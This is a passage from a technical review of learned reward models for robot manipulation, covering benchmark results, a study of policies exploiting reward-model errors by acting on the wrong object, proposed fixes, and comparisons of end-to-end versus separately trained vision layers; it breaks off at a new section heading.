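The best models were good at ranking finished attempts. Liang and colleagues used 28 tasks in which some attempts got further than others, and checked how often the attempt with the highest final score was also the most complete. This happened in 85% of cases for GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, and 75% for Flora-Rewarder, a specialised model with 27 billion parameters. Random choice would have been right in 44%, and TOPReward was right in 38%. With only 28 tasks, differences of a few points between models mean little, but the best models are clearly better than chance.

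Ranking all the attempts together also worked. Every attempt in Robometer's top tenth was a full success, as were 93% of the attempts in RoboReward's top tenth. In a random selection, 47% were full successes.

The models differed more on the hardest failures. Liang and colleagues took 34 failed attempts from the action-and-effect and constraint groups and counted how many each model scored at least as high as the median full success at the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer, but 56% for TOPReward and 72% for VLAC-8B, another specialised model.

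#### Noticing lost progress

The models did much worse within an attempt. Liang and colleagues compared each model's scores one second apart and checked whether they moved in the same direction as the true progress. Of 17,381 changes in the true score, 1,702 were falls. For each direction they calculated

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For falls, recall is the share of real falls that the model detected, and precision is the share of its predicted falls that were real. The general VLMs either received two consecutive images and chose between "rise" and "fall", or received the whole video and gave a completion percentage for each image.

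| Model | Value-order correlation | Rising F1 | Falling precision | Falling recall | Falling F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.898 | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole video | 0.929 | 0.895 | 0.697 | 0.237 | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, two images | – | 0.925 | 0.326 | 0.355 | 0.340 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.919 | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.829 | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.252 |
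| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.893 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 |
| TOPReward | 0.379 | 0.693 | 0.111 | 0.503 | 0.182 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.807 | 0.410 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 |
| Clock | 1.000 | 0.949 | – | 0 | 0 |

No model detected falls reliably. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest falling F1 from a single camera, but it missed three quarters of the falls when given the whole video. Given two images at a time, it detected more falls, but two thirds of its detections were false. The clock had the highest rising F1 because nine in ten changes are rises, so nearly all the useful evidence comes from the falls.

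The typical specialised model also gave false alarms, predicting a drop in progress on a quarter of the steps where the robot was making progress. A policy rewarded for changes in the score would therefore lose reward for many good actions. RoboReward's five grades are so coarse that its score stayed the same on 73% of the changes in progress. This is consistent with its weak results when the same 4-billion-parameter model scored every step of a real robot's training.

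How often the models detected a fall depended on its cause. The general VLMs predicted a fall clearly more often after a dropped object than they did overall, but hardly more often after a placement in the wrong location. Robometer did better on wrong placements, but no specialised model detected more than half of them. A dropped object looks like a setback in any task, but a neat placement in the wrong basket looks like success unless the model checks the basket against the instruction.

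Falls were easier to detect when they undid a completed part of the task. Robometer caught 55% of these falls, while VLAC-Cut, the best specialised model on falls overall, caught 15%. These figures come from only 66 falls in seven attempts. In a larger set of 131 attempts with setbacks or incomplete endings, 17 of the 27 evaluators tracked elapsed time more closely than true progress in most cases.

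#### Missing evidence

Hiding the decisive part of the scene made 24 of 26 evaluators less accurate, and none of the 26 had an output for "the camera does not show enough". In 22 videos, the camera showed none of the task. Six of the seven general VLMs, asked about two images at a time, still reported progress on 55% to 99% of the changes.

However, the prompt for these comparisons allowed only "rise" or "fall", so the VLMs couldn't decline to answer. When they scored the whole video instead, their scores for the same 22 videos hardly changed, which is more sensible. The result therefore shows that current reward models have no way to report missing evidence, but not whether a VLM could do so if the prompt allowed it.

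Extra camera views helped most models that could combine them. On 205 clips with three synchronised views, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 score for identifying "falling" in pairs of images rose from 0.348 to 0.514. Most specialised models with separate inputs for several cameras also improved, but their answers depended on which camera the researchers treated as the main one.

### A second benchmark with mostly failures

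Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Yuheng*, found a similar weakness with different videos and labels. Their benchmark has 1,101 attempts at 90 tasks, and 60% of the attempts are unsuccessful. One measure is how often a model matches the labels when judging which of two moments in the same attempt is further along, or whether they are about equal. Robometer matched the labels on 80.1% of pairs from successful attempts but only 63.2% from unsuccessful ones. The rate fell from 79.1% to 60.5% for Flora-Rewarder and from 81.5% to 66.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

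Liu and colleagues' own model reached 80.9% and 69.4%. It receives key images from a successful demonstration, each marked with a progress value. GPT-6 Astra received the same images, but Robometer and Flora-Rewarder can't use them. The same procedure also produced the benchmark's labels and the new model's training labels, although people reviewed and corrected the benchmark's labels. These advantages make the comparison between models less convincing, but they don't explain why the older models did worse on failures than on successes.

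More recordings of mistakes are becoming available. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 3,156 robot episodes with labels for individual errors, such as empty grasps and dropped objects. The data cover only two tasks. Every episode ends in success, so the data can test how a reward model's score responds to a setback but not to a final failure.

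### Agreement with people

A robot can complete a task in a way that nobody would want. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested three reward models: ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine, and GVL with GPT-5 as its VLM. They compared the models with RoboArena's human evaluators, who had graded several policies' attempts at the same task from 0 to 100. For each pair of attempts with different grades, the researchers checked whether the model ranked the two in the same order as the evaluator.

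The three reward models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for turning objects and pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools. In one video, a robot pours nuts from a cup and spills some outside the plate, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND keep rising. In another, a robot lifts a lid as instructed but knocks it into a bowl it was told to avoid, and all three models give high scores.

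Part of the disagreement may arise because Tian and colleagues scored each attempt by adding up the model's outputs over all steps, which favours long attempts. If a progress score rises evenly from 0 to 1, a success in 50 steps totals about 25 and an equally good one in 100 steps totals about 50. Comparing scores at the last step would have avoided this, but the scores would still have risen during the spill.

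Tian and colleagues also tried giving GVL examples of bad behaviour. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures raised agreement by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a score for each moment of those failures raised it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain may be smaller on tasks without recorded failures.

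### Which uses the tests support

The tests support using the best current models to choose among finished attempts. The model only has to rank the attempts correctly, and an occasional mistake results in one bad choice. When the manner of execution matters, agreement with human judgments is the more relevant test, and for pouring or tool use that agreement is still too low to rely on.

Filtering training data also relies on scoring finished attempts, but it works well only if few failures score above the cut-off. Suppose a laboratory has 100 full successes and 100 deceptive failures, and keeps everything that scores at least as high as the median success. It keeps about 50 successes. At Robometer's error rate on deceptive failures, it also keeps 9 failures, or 15% of the selection. At TOPReward's rate, it keeps 56 failures, more than half of the selection. Ordinary failures are easier to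 reject, so real selections should usually contain a smaller share of failures.

A low error on RoboRewardBench is useful evidence that a reward model can provide a single reward at the end of each episode, if the policy already has some skill and the laboratory also checks the model on its own robot. The benchmark doesn't test whether the model can score each step.

A reward model has to meet the strictest requirements when it supplies the reward at every step, because training pushes the policy towards whatever behaviour scores well. The model should lower its score when progress is lost, reject wrong placements and detect when the camera shows too little to judge. No model in RRM-Bench-1K did all of this. The requirements are less strict if the score is used only as a shaping potential alongside a reliable success signal.

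Value-order correlation is not enough on its own for any of these uses, and EPIC is mainly useful in simulators and benchmarks with a known reward. A good result on recorded failures does not cover new failures that a policy can produce during training, so a laboratory also has to test the reward model on the policy's own attempts.

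## What happens when a policy is optimised against the reward model

*CriticHack* tested frozen reward models by training policies for simulated robots on them. The simulator recorded where every object ended up, so the paper could compare what the policies did with the scores they received. Success rates rose during training, but the policies also acted on the wrong object more often.

### Opening the wrong drawer

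In the main task, a robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it is already partly open. An episode counts as a wrong-object failure if the arm fails at the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The initial policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test episodes and committed a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. In the other 68.7%, it usually made little progress.

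The researchers then trained this policy with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO for 5,040 episodes per run. At the end of each episode, Robometer received eight frames and the instruction, and its estimated probability of success became the reward. Control runs used a ground-truth reward from the simulator, based on how much of the required 54 mm the middle drawer had opened. Other runs used RoboReward's 8-billion-parameter model or the reward recipe that Liang and colleagues published with Robometer. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

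| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Ground truth | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five Robometer runs increased both outcomes, whereas the control's 1.6-point change could be chance. The researchers then did three more runs with each of these two rewards. Across all eight runs per reward, Robometer led to 8.3 ± 3.3 points more wrong-object failures than the ground-truth reward. The task, initial policy and algorithm were the same, so the reward caused the difference.

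The recipe ends an episode when Robometer's success probability passes 0.6. In drawer episodes from a related experiment, the probability passed this threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes, and it did so earlier in the failures, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 in the successes. Ending an episode early avoids the recipe's penalty for each remaining step, so opening the wrong drawer usually received more reward than opening the right one.

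The researchers also ran policies trained in the simulator, without further training, on a real arm in front of a matching cabinet. Each row below covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with ground truth | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The differences in success are small enough to be chance. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures is too large to be chance, although its 95% interval is wide, from about 4 to 25 points.

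### Why the usual checks pass

Engineers usually check that the reward model separates successes from failures, and that success rises during training. Robometer passed both checks here.

A common measure of separation is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. On the initial policy's episodes, Robometer reached 0.850, which looks good. But the figure was 0.914 against ordinary failures and only 0.539 against wrong-object failures. Just 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer, or 17%, so they had little influence on the total:

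0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

To find the source of the error, the researchers rescored the same frames with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero, so Robometer does respond to the kind of action requested. But with "open the top drawer", episodes in which the arm opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those in which it opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer had not learned to connect the words "top" and "middle" to the right drawers.

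The success rate rose steadily, masking the new wrong-object failures, because the policy had so many ordinary failures to improve on. In five Robometer runs from a second initial policy, 302 test episodes changed from ordinary failures to successes and 189 from ordinary failures to wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

### The reweighting rule

Fine-tuning usually limits how far a policy can move from its starting point. One way to write this aim is to maximise

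average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the initial policy, π is the trained one, and π(τ) is the probability that π produces the episode τ. The KL divergence measures how far the behaviour has moved:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = sum over all episodes of π(τ) ln(π(τ)/π₀(τ))

A large β allows little change. Suppose training shifts a tiny amount of probability from one episode to another. The objective rises if the second episode has a larger value of

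r(τ) − β ln(π(τ)/π₀(τ))

At the best policy, no such shift can help, so this expression must equal the same constant, c, for every episode. Solving for π gives

π(τ) = π₀(τ) exp((r(τ) − c)/β)

The constant only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the rule is usually written

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β)

Training multiplies each episode's initial probability by a factor that grows with its reward. The table shows this effect for the drawer task, with β = 0.5 and each episode's reward set to the mean for its class.

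| Outcome | Initial share | Mean reward | exp(r/β) | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common, and the other failures less common. The five Robometer runs ended at about 27% success and 25% wrong-object failures. The prediction is close to these figures partly because of the choice of β. In the researchers' calculation, which used each episode's reward and set β from the reward gained in training, the rule predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The measured increases over all eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. PPO follows the rule only approximately, because the rule reweights what the initial policy already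 does, whereas training also produces new behaviour.

When training is gentle, an outcome becomes more frequent if its mean reward is above the average for all episodes, here 0.32. Wrong-object failures score 0.61, so they become more frequent even if successes score higher.

The danger also depends on how skilled the policy is. If a policy succeeded in 90% of episodes and each of the two kinds of failure occurred in 5%, the same class rewards would average 0.62. The reward for wrong-object failures would then be slightly below average, and these failures would start to become less frequent.

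Stronger training puts more weight on the highest scores. For the second initial policy, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for successes. The researchers froze that policy's network and let an algorithm choose among 24 fixed noise sequences, each of which produced different movements. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 of 64 episodes, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. This is the familiar form of reward hacking, which can be detected from a falling success rate.

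### Predictions for stacked cubes

The researchers also tested the rule on a task in which the arm has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a second cube, the decoy. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target. The relevant comparison is therefore between the scores for decoy stacks and target stacks, not between those for decoy stacks and all episodes.

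Robometer gave higher scores when the arm stacked the cube from the second position, regardless of which cube was there. When the target was in the first position and a nearly identical red decoy was in the second, stacking the decoy scored 0.67 on average and stacking the target scored 0.55. The researchers recorded a prediction for each arrangement before training three policies on it.

| Target position | Decoy | Predicted to increase wrong-object stacks? | Before | After |
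|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Yes | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No | 18% | 0% |

In the last arrangement, Robometer scored stacks of the blue decoy so low that the target's position was the better choice on average. Success rose above 80% in both arrangements where the rule predicted no increase. A ground-truth reward eliminated wrong-object stacks in all three arrangements. The first two rows are especially persuasive because swapping the two cubes alone reversed the result.

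### What average accuracy leaves out

These results are consistent with the correlation of 0.83 that Lee and colleagues found between a reward model's accuracy and policy performance. They measured performance by task success, which also rose in the drawer experiments. A more accurate reward model can lead to more successes while assigning the wrong reward to one particular failure, and an average over all episodes gives that failure little weight.

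The reweighting rule predicted that failure better than accuracy did. In the drawer runs with fixed noise sequences, the change in wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between the reward for those failures and the average reward, but only 0.10 with the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures. Both figures are imprecise because there were only five runs. Across 26 settings covering both tasks and two reward models, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures was 0.89.

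A reward model's accuracy on recordings can also be a poor guide to how often a policy trained with it succeeds. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) found only a loose relationship between the two on a real robot. The original Robometer scored a failed pouring attempt 0.77, while a person had scored it 0.4, and a version trained further on simulated failures did little better on that recording. Yet the policy trained with the second version poured successfully in 60% of trials, compared with 35% for the policy trained with the original.

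### A check before training

The reweighting rule needs only episodes from the initial policy, so an engineer can apply it before any training:

1. Run the initial policy on the test scenes.
2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every episode with the reward model.
4. Compare the mean score of wrong-object failures with that of the episodes they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more frequent.

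In *CriticHack*, the check took 120 to 512 episodes, at most a tenth of a single training run. A simulator or a person watching the videos can supply the labels. The check gave the right answer in all nine studies that tried it, and seven of the predictions were made before training. It would also have given a warning on the real robot, where Robometer averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 for all episodes.

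The check works only if somebody thinks of the failure first and the initial policy produces it often enough to measure. It would miss a trick that appears only during training, as may have happened with the hand that blocked the camera's view of an object.

If the check predicts a problem, optimising the policy less is not a good solution. In runs from the second initial policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points and success by 1.1 points a quarter of the way through training. By the end, failures had risen by 3.8 points and success by 8.4. Stopping early would have avoided most of the increase in failures but given up most of the improvement in success.

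### Rendering the scene again

To repair this, the researchers remove the evidence that misleads Robometer. After each episode, the simulator restores the scene at each of the eight frames, returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and renders the images again. Robometer then scores the new images with the same instruction. If the arm has pulled the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its original position and the middle drawer still shut.

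On the initial policy's episodes, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19 and that of successes only from 0.64 to 0.61. Three training runs then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as the ground-truth reward. On the real robot, wrong-object failures occurred in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained on the original images. In the cube arrangement where Robometer had done the most harm, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong-object stacks disappeared.

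Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. Under this rule, success on the drawer task fell from 88 to 25 of 512 episodes, because the policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of the original 88 successes.

The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that stores the position of every object, and someone has to specify which objects the instruction names. A camera on a real robot can't provide those positions, so the policies had to train in simulation before they ran on the arm. The reset also hides side effects. A policy that opens both drawers gets the same reward as one that opens only the drawer named in the instruction, which would be a problem if opening the other drawer did damage.

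The study covers two simulated tasks, only one of which was repeated on hardware, with one to eight runs per reward. In both tasks, a wrong object stood close to the target, and the main initial policies already chose it in 14% to 20% of episodes. The experiments therefore don't establish how common the problem is elsewhere. In the wider set of runs with fixed noise sequences, wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 settings.

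### Labels, failure examples and ensembles

Outcome labels can correct the reward without a second rendering. The researchers trained a small success classifier, the verifier, on 384 labelled drawer episodes. Three quarters of these came from policies in earlier training runs, so they included the kinds of behaviour that policy training produces. Asking a person about images during training serves the same purpose. The table gives the changes in percentage points for policies that started from the second initial policy.

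| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Verifier | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer × verifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |

The verifier worked well, but adding Robometer to it brought no measurable benefit. A laboratory that can label several hundred episodes of a task may not need a general reward model for it. The simulator provided the labels in this study, but on a real robot a person would have to provide them for every new task.

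Better training data could make a reward model harder to exploit across many tasks, so the work would not have to be repeated for each one. *CriticHack* recommends hard negatives, examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene. RoboReward and Robometer had both been trained on mismatched instructions, but they still rewarded opening the wrong drawer.

*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) creates hard negatives by editing frames from a successful recording so that the robot handles the wrong object, or so that something else replaces the target object. An edited frame from 60% of the way through the recording has a target score of −0.6 instead of 0.6. The more convincing the wrong action looks, the lower its target score. A policy trained with the complete system succeeded in 71 of 80 real insertions. That figure doesn't isolate the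 effect of the edited images or measure how often the robot chose the wrong object.

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues provide more direct evidence that failure examples help. They adapted Robometer with a small number of failures from one of four sources: an operator guiding the arm by hand, the policy's own attempts, videos of people, or a simulated copy of the scene. They then fine-tuned π0 on three real tasks and tested each policy in 20 trials per task. Policies trained with the original Robometer had an average success rate of 40%, compared with 60% to 73.3% for those trained with the adapted versions. Guiding the arm by hand worked best but took the most time, and the quicker sources did nearly as well.

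Most of the harm from the original model occurred in the cup-stacking task. The model gave a score of about 0.5 before the robot had moved anything, because some cups were already stacked. Training with it lowered success from 45% to 5%, even though a person also labelled each episode as a success or failure, as in all these runs. The results cover only overall success, so it is unclear whether the same examples would reduce wrong-object failures.

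Training several reward models and lowering the reward when they disagree can help if the models make different mistakes. On the drawer task, Robometer and RoboReward both scored wrong-object failures too highly, so combining them would probably not have helped. RoboReward gave these failures an average of 0.95, compared with 0.79 for all episodes. *CriticHack* cites earlier support for ensembles but does not test whether they prevent wrong-object failures. Its verifier for the stacking task successfully combined three small networks, but that success could be due to their training on outcome labels.

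### Withholding reward when a match is uncertain

Some reward models can instead give no reward when they are unsure. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, compare the robot's last few frames with every short clip from one successful demonstration. The best match indicates how far the robot has got. The policy receives a reward of 1 only if

similarity ≥ threshold for that clip, and progress > highest progress so far

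Suppose RARM has recorded the robot's progress as 0.4, and the robot now best matches a demonstration clip at 0.5. A confident match gives a reward of 1 and raises the recorded progress to 0.5, while a doubtful one gives 0 and leaves it at 0.4. The policy can't collect more reward by hovering, because RARM rewards the same progress only once. It sets its thresholds by comparing parts of the demonstration with one another, so it needs no examples of failure.

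Yang and colleagues compared the total reward for one failed and one successful attempt at folding cloth. The failure received half as much reward as the success with the threshold, and 1.89 times as much without it. Under the same rule of rewarding only new progress, Robometer gave the failure 88% of the success's reward. A single pair of recordings is weak evidence, but the results of training on a real robot are consistent with it. The table shows the number of successes in 30 trials after 90 training episodes.

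| Task | Before training | Success-only reward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass an object between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

Unlike Robometer, RARM has the advantage of a demonstration for each task, but its threshold protects mainly against unfamiliar behaviour. Opening the neighbouring drawer may look very similar to the demonstration, and Yang and colleagues note that their model compares images without reasoning about their meaning. They did not measure wrong-object failures, so RARM could be as vulnerable to them as Robometer is.

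### Checking events in the recording

*ARS* (Hu, Lu et al., 2026) directly addresses the problem of wrong objects. It uses two copies of a general VLM with 27 billion parameters. One takes a recording and outputs a proposed timeline of events, such as "the gripper lifts the cup". The other checks each event against selected frames and corrects it if needed before assigning progress scores.

One test used 500 simulated recordings of a robot moving one of two objects. The reward model was given an instruction that named the other object, and its score was how much of the video passed without a false increase in progress, with 1 being ideal. Robometer scored 0.240, even though its output rose almost perfectly with time when the instruction was correct. ARS scored 0.918, and using it to correct Robometer's output raised Robometer's score to 0.915.

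The event checks may not account for most of this result, since the same VLM scored 0.900 when Hu and colleagues gave it a single GVL-style prompt. But it was much worse than ARS at tracking progress under correct instructions, with a value-order correlation of 0.637 compared with 0.995.

The checks helped more clearly on longer tasks. Hu and colleagues scored 4,096 recorded attempts at household tasks in simulation and trained policies to imitate only the parts where progress rose. Success was 57.9% when ARS selected the parts and 46.8% when Robometer did, compared with 44.2% when policies imitated all the data. Without the second round of checking, ARS reached 52.3%. On a real robot that had to fasten three screws in a washing machine panel, imitating demonstrations alone gave 58.0% success. Adding every recorded attempt lowered this to 50.5%, while adding only the parts ARS selected raised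 it to 72.0%. Each of these figures comes from 200 trials of one trained policy.

Like GVL and TOPReward, ARS scored only existing recordings, so no policy could learn to exploit its errors. It is unsuitable as a live reward at every step because it uses later frames to decide what happened earlier and needs about 25 VLM queries for each long recording. Hu and colleagues suggest using its scores to train a smaller, faster reward model, which would need its own test against a policy in training.

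## End-to-end policies compared with separately trained perception

A reward model shapes what a policy learns to do, but the policy also has to find the relevant details in its camera images. Engineers can train the policy's vision and control layers together, or train the vision layers first and then build the controller on top. Each approach has performed better in some experiments, under different conditions. Almost all of these experiments used hand-written rewards or rewards calculated by a simulator, so they are only indirect evidence about policies trained with a learned reward.

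### What each approach can gain

Vision layers trained for another purpose may discard information that the controller needs. Suppose a robot has to push a peg into a slot. In one image the peg is 3 mm too far to the left, and in another it is 3 mm too far to the right. If a frozen encoder f turns both images into the same code, the policy π gives every action a the same probability in both situations:

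π(a | f(image₁)) = π(a | f(image₂))

If the two situations are equally common, the policy's first correction goes in the right direction only half the time. Further training of the control layers can't improve this, because the difference never reaches them. Joint training also uses the reward for successful insertions to adjust the encoder, which can learn to tell the two images apart.

Training perception separately allows the use of more informative labels. An image labelled with the position of a drawer handle gives the vision layers three exact numbers, while a reward is a single number that also depends on everything else the robot did. One perception module can also serve many tasks, and faults are easier to trace. If the robot misses the handle, an engineer can compare the module's estimate of the handle's position with the real one. If the estimate is 2 cm off, the fault is probably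 in perception, whereas if it is correct, the fault is probably in the controller.

*VIGOR-MPC* (Trisovic, Rickenbach and colleagues, 2026) adds the safety argument that a conventional controller can treat the edge of a road as a hard limit when it plans, whereas an end-to-end policy has no such mechanism. It also argues that end-to-end policies need a lot of data and need further training when conditions change.

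### Fixed vision layers on a real robot

*End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine, Finn and colleagues, 2016) compared the two approaches on a two-armed robot that had to hang a coat hanger on a rack, insert a block into a shape-sorting cube, fit the claw of a toy hammer under a nail, and screw a cap onto a bottle. The policy received images from one camera along with the arm's joint readings, and set the joint torques 20 times a second.

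The hand-written reward penalised large torques and the distance between three points on the gripper and their target positions. During training, the robot usually held the target object in its other hand, which gave the program the object's exact position. The algorithm used this information to optimise a simple controller for each starting arrangement, then trained the network to produce the same actions from images. It alternated between the two steps to keep the actions of the controllers and the network similar.

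Levine and colleagues first trained the vision layers to predict the target object's position from about 1,000 images. In the joint version, they then trained the whole network. In a second version, they kept the vision layers fixed and gave the controller the 32 image points those layers tracked. In a third, they gave the controller only the predicted position. The table gives success rates for object positions used in training.

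| Task | Joint training | Fixed vision layers | Predicted position only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger | 100% | 88.9% | 55.6% |
| Shape-sorting cube | 96.3% | 70.4% | 0% |
| Toy hammer | 91.1% | 62.2% | 8.9% |
| Bottle cap | 88.9% | 55.6% | – |

Across the four tasks, joint training succeeded in 109 of 117 trials, and the fixed vision layers succeeded in 78. The gap was smaller for new object positions (90% against 78%) and larger with clutter or other visual distractions (79% against 47%). The third version did badly because its predicted position was off by more than a centimetre on average, while many of the tasks allowed errors of only a few millimetres.

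These results favour joint training, but not from scratch. The joint policy also started from vision layers trained to predict positions, because Levine and colleagues expected that learning basic visual features through the task would take many more iterations. With this pretraining, each task needed three to four hours of training, including only about 15 minutes of robot movement. The policies still tended to fail when the background changed drastically.

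### Features learned for something else

The training objective for the vision layers can matter more than whether they are trained separately. Lötzsch's bachelor's thesis, *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Continuous Control of Robotic Arms* (2017), used a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach a target. The simulator calculated the reward from the gripper's distance to it. An autoencoder, which learns to compress images and reconstruct them, reproduced the scene almost perfectly. But the best of six policies trained on its compressed codes solved only 25% of test episodes, a rate a random policy might also have achieved, while an end-to-end policy solved 87%.

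The 87% result comes from a single training run. The two approaches also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, and the one paired with the autoencoder failed repeatedly when Lötzsch tried it end-to-end, so the gap between 25% and 87% can't be attributed to the features alone.

Another experiment in the thesis is more informative because it kept the algorithm the same. Lötzsch trained the autoencoder to predict the arm's angles and the target's position as well as reconstruct the image. The best of six policies then solved 90% of episodes. The encoder was still trained separately from the policy, but its objective now included the quantities the task depended on.

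Broad training can also produce useful features without labels from the task. In *RRL*, Shah and Kumar (2021) froze a network trained to classify 1.28 million photographs and used its output as the input to a policy for a simulated robot hand. The hand had to hammer a nail, open a door, reposition a pen and move an object. The simulator gave a reward only for completing the task, and 25 human demonstrations helped the policy get started.

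Shah and Kumar's policy, which used visual features learned from photographs, often performed nearly as well as one that received exact object positions. FERM, an earlier method that learns its visual features for each task, was unstable, failed at moving the object and needed about five times as much computation. FERM also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the features. In another test, Shah and Kumar changed only the features, and performance was much worse when they used codes of the same length from an autoencoder trained on task images. The photograph features were not enough to solve the tasks without demonstrations.

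The result was reversed on a set of simpler simulated tasks. The next table compares the frozen photograph features with RAD, which trains its encoder together with the policy. The last column uses an encoder that RAD trained on the cart-pole task, kept frozen while a new policy learns each task. Scores are averages after 500,000 steps, with the simulator's reward.

| Task | Photograph features | Joint training (RAD) | Frozen cart-pole encoder |
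|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 357 | 863 | 875 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 422 | 947 | 789 |
| Reach a target | 382 | 955 | 53 |
| Run on two legs | 154 | 728 | 203 |
| Walk | 148 | 918 | 182 |

Shah and Kumar think the features learned from photographs did poorly because these scenes look artificial. The last column shows that a jointly trained encoder can work very well for one task and be nearly useless for another, even when the images are similar, so each new task may require new vision layers.

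### Pretrained features inside world models

Frozen features have a further disadvantage when the agent learns to predict its own rewards, as Dreamer does. In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024) replaced most of the encoder in two such agents with a frozen pretrained network, such as CLIP or VIP, connected to the rest of the agent by a single trainable layer. Across ten simulated tasks, agents with encoders trained from scratch usually learned at least as quickly, and they did better overall on colours, sizes and objects held back from training.

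To find out why, Schneider and colleagues tested the agents' predictions on 200 recordings of a pendulum task. Agents with larger errors in predicted reward tended to perform worse, with a correlation of −0.66. The correlation with errors in predicted movement was only −0.22, which could be chance. The encoders trained from scratch also separated high-reward from low-reward situations more clearly.

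In these agents, the same code feeds both the policy and the reward prediction. A detail missing from the code can therefore both mislead the policy and distort the reward it trains on. The correlation doesn't prove that this caused the poor performance, and one pretrained network predicted rewards well but still led to a weak agent. The reward head learned from the simulator's true reward, so the experiment doesn't cover rewards learned from human judgments or video.

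Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the earlier tests were too mild because the agents had already seen colours and sizes vary during training, whereas a robot in use may meet a kind of change it has never seen. Jones and colleagues trained Dreamer agents to pick up objects and to drive on a motorway, using the simulator's reward for both tasks. They tested two pretrained networks, CLIP and DINOv2, with all layers frozen, only the last quarter of the layers trained, or all layers trained.

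Pretraining again made no clear difference to learning speed, and the agent whose encoder was trained from scratch did best on unfamiliar objects and positions. But when the table had a darker wood texture, that agent tended to turn its wrist camera away from the table and did worse than one acting at random. The agent with a partly trained DINOv2 lost 28% of its usual return. In driving tests with rain, fog and darkness, the agent trained from scratch lost 87% of its return in the hardest conditions, compared with 33% for the agent with a frozen DINOv2.

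The versions of CLIP and DINOv2 with all layers trained also failed on the new table and in the worst weather, so starting from a pretrained network was not enough. Training all the layers had erased much of what the networks had learned in pretraining. Training only the last quarter of the layers gave the highest return in three of the four hardest comparisons. With three runs per version, the ranking of the better versions is uncertain, but the performance of the encoder trained from scratch fell sharply in both environments.

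### One navigation system trained in three ways

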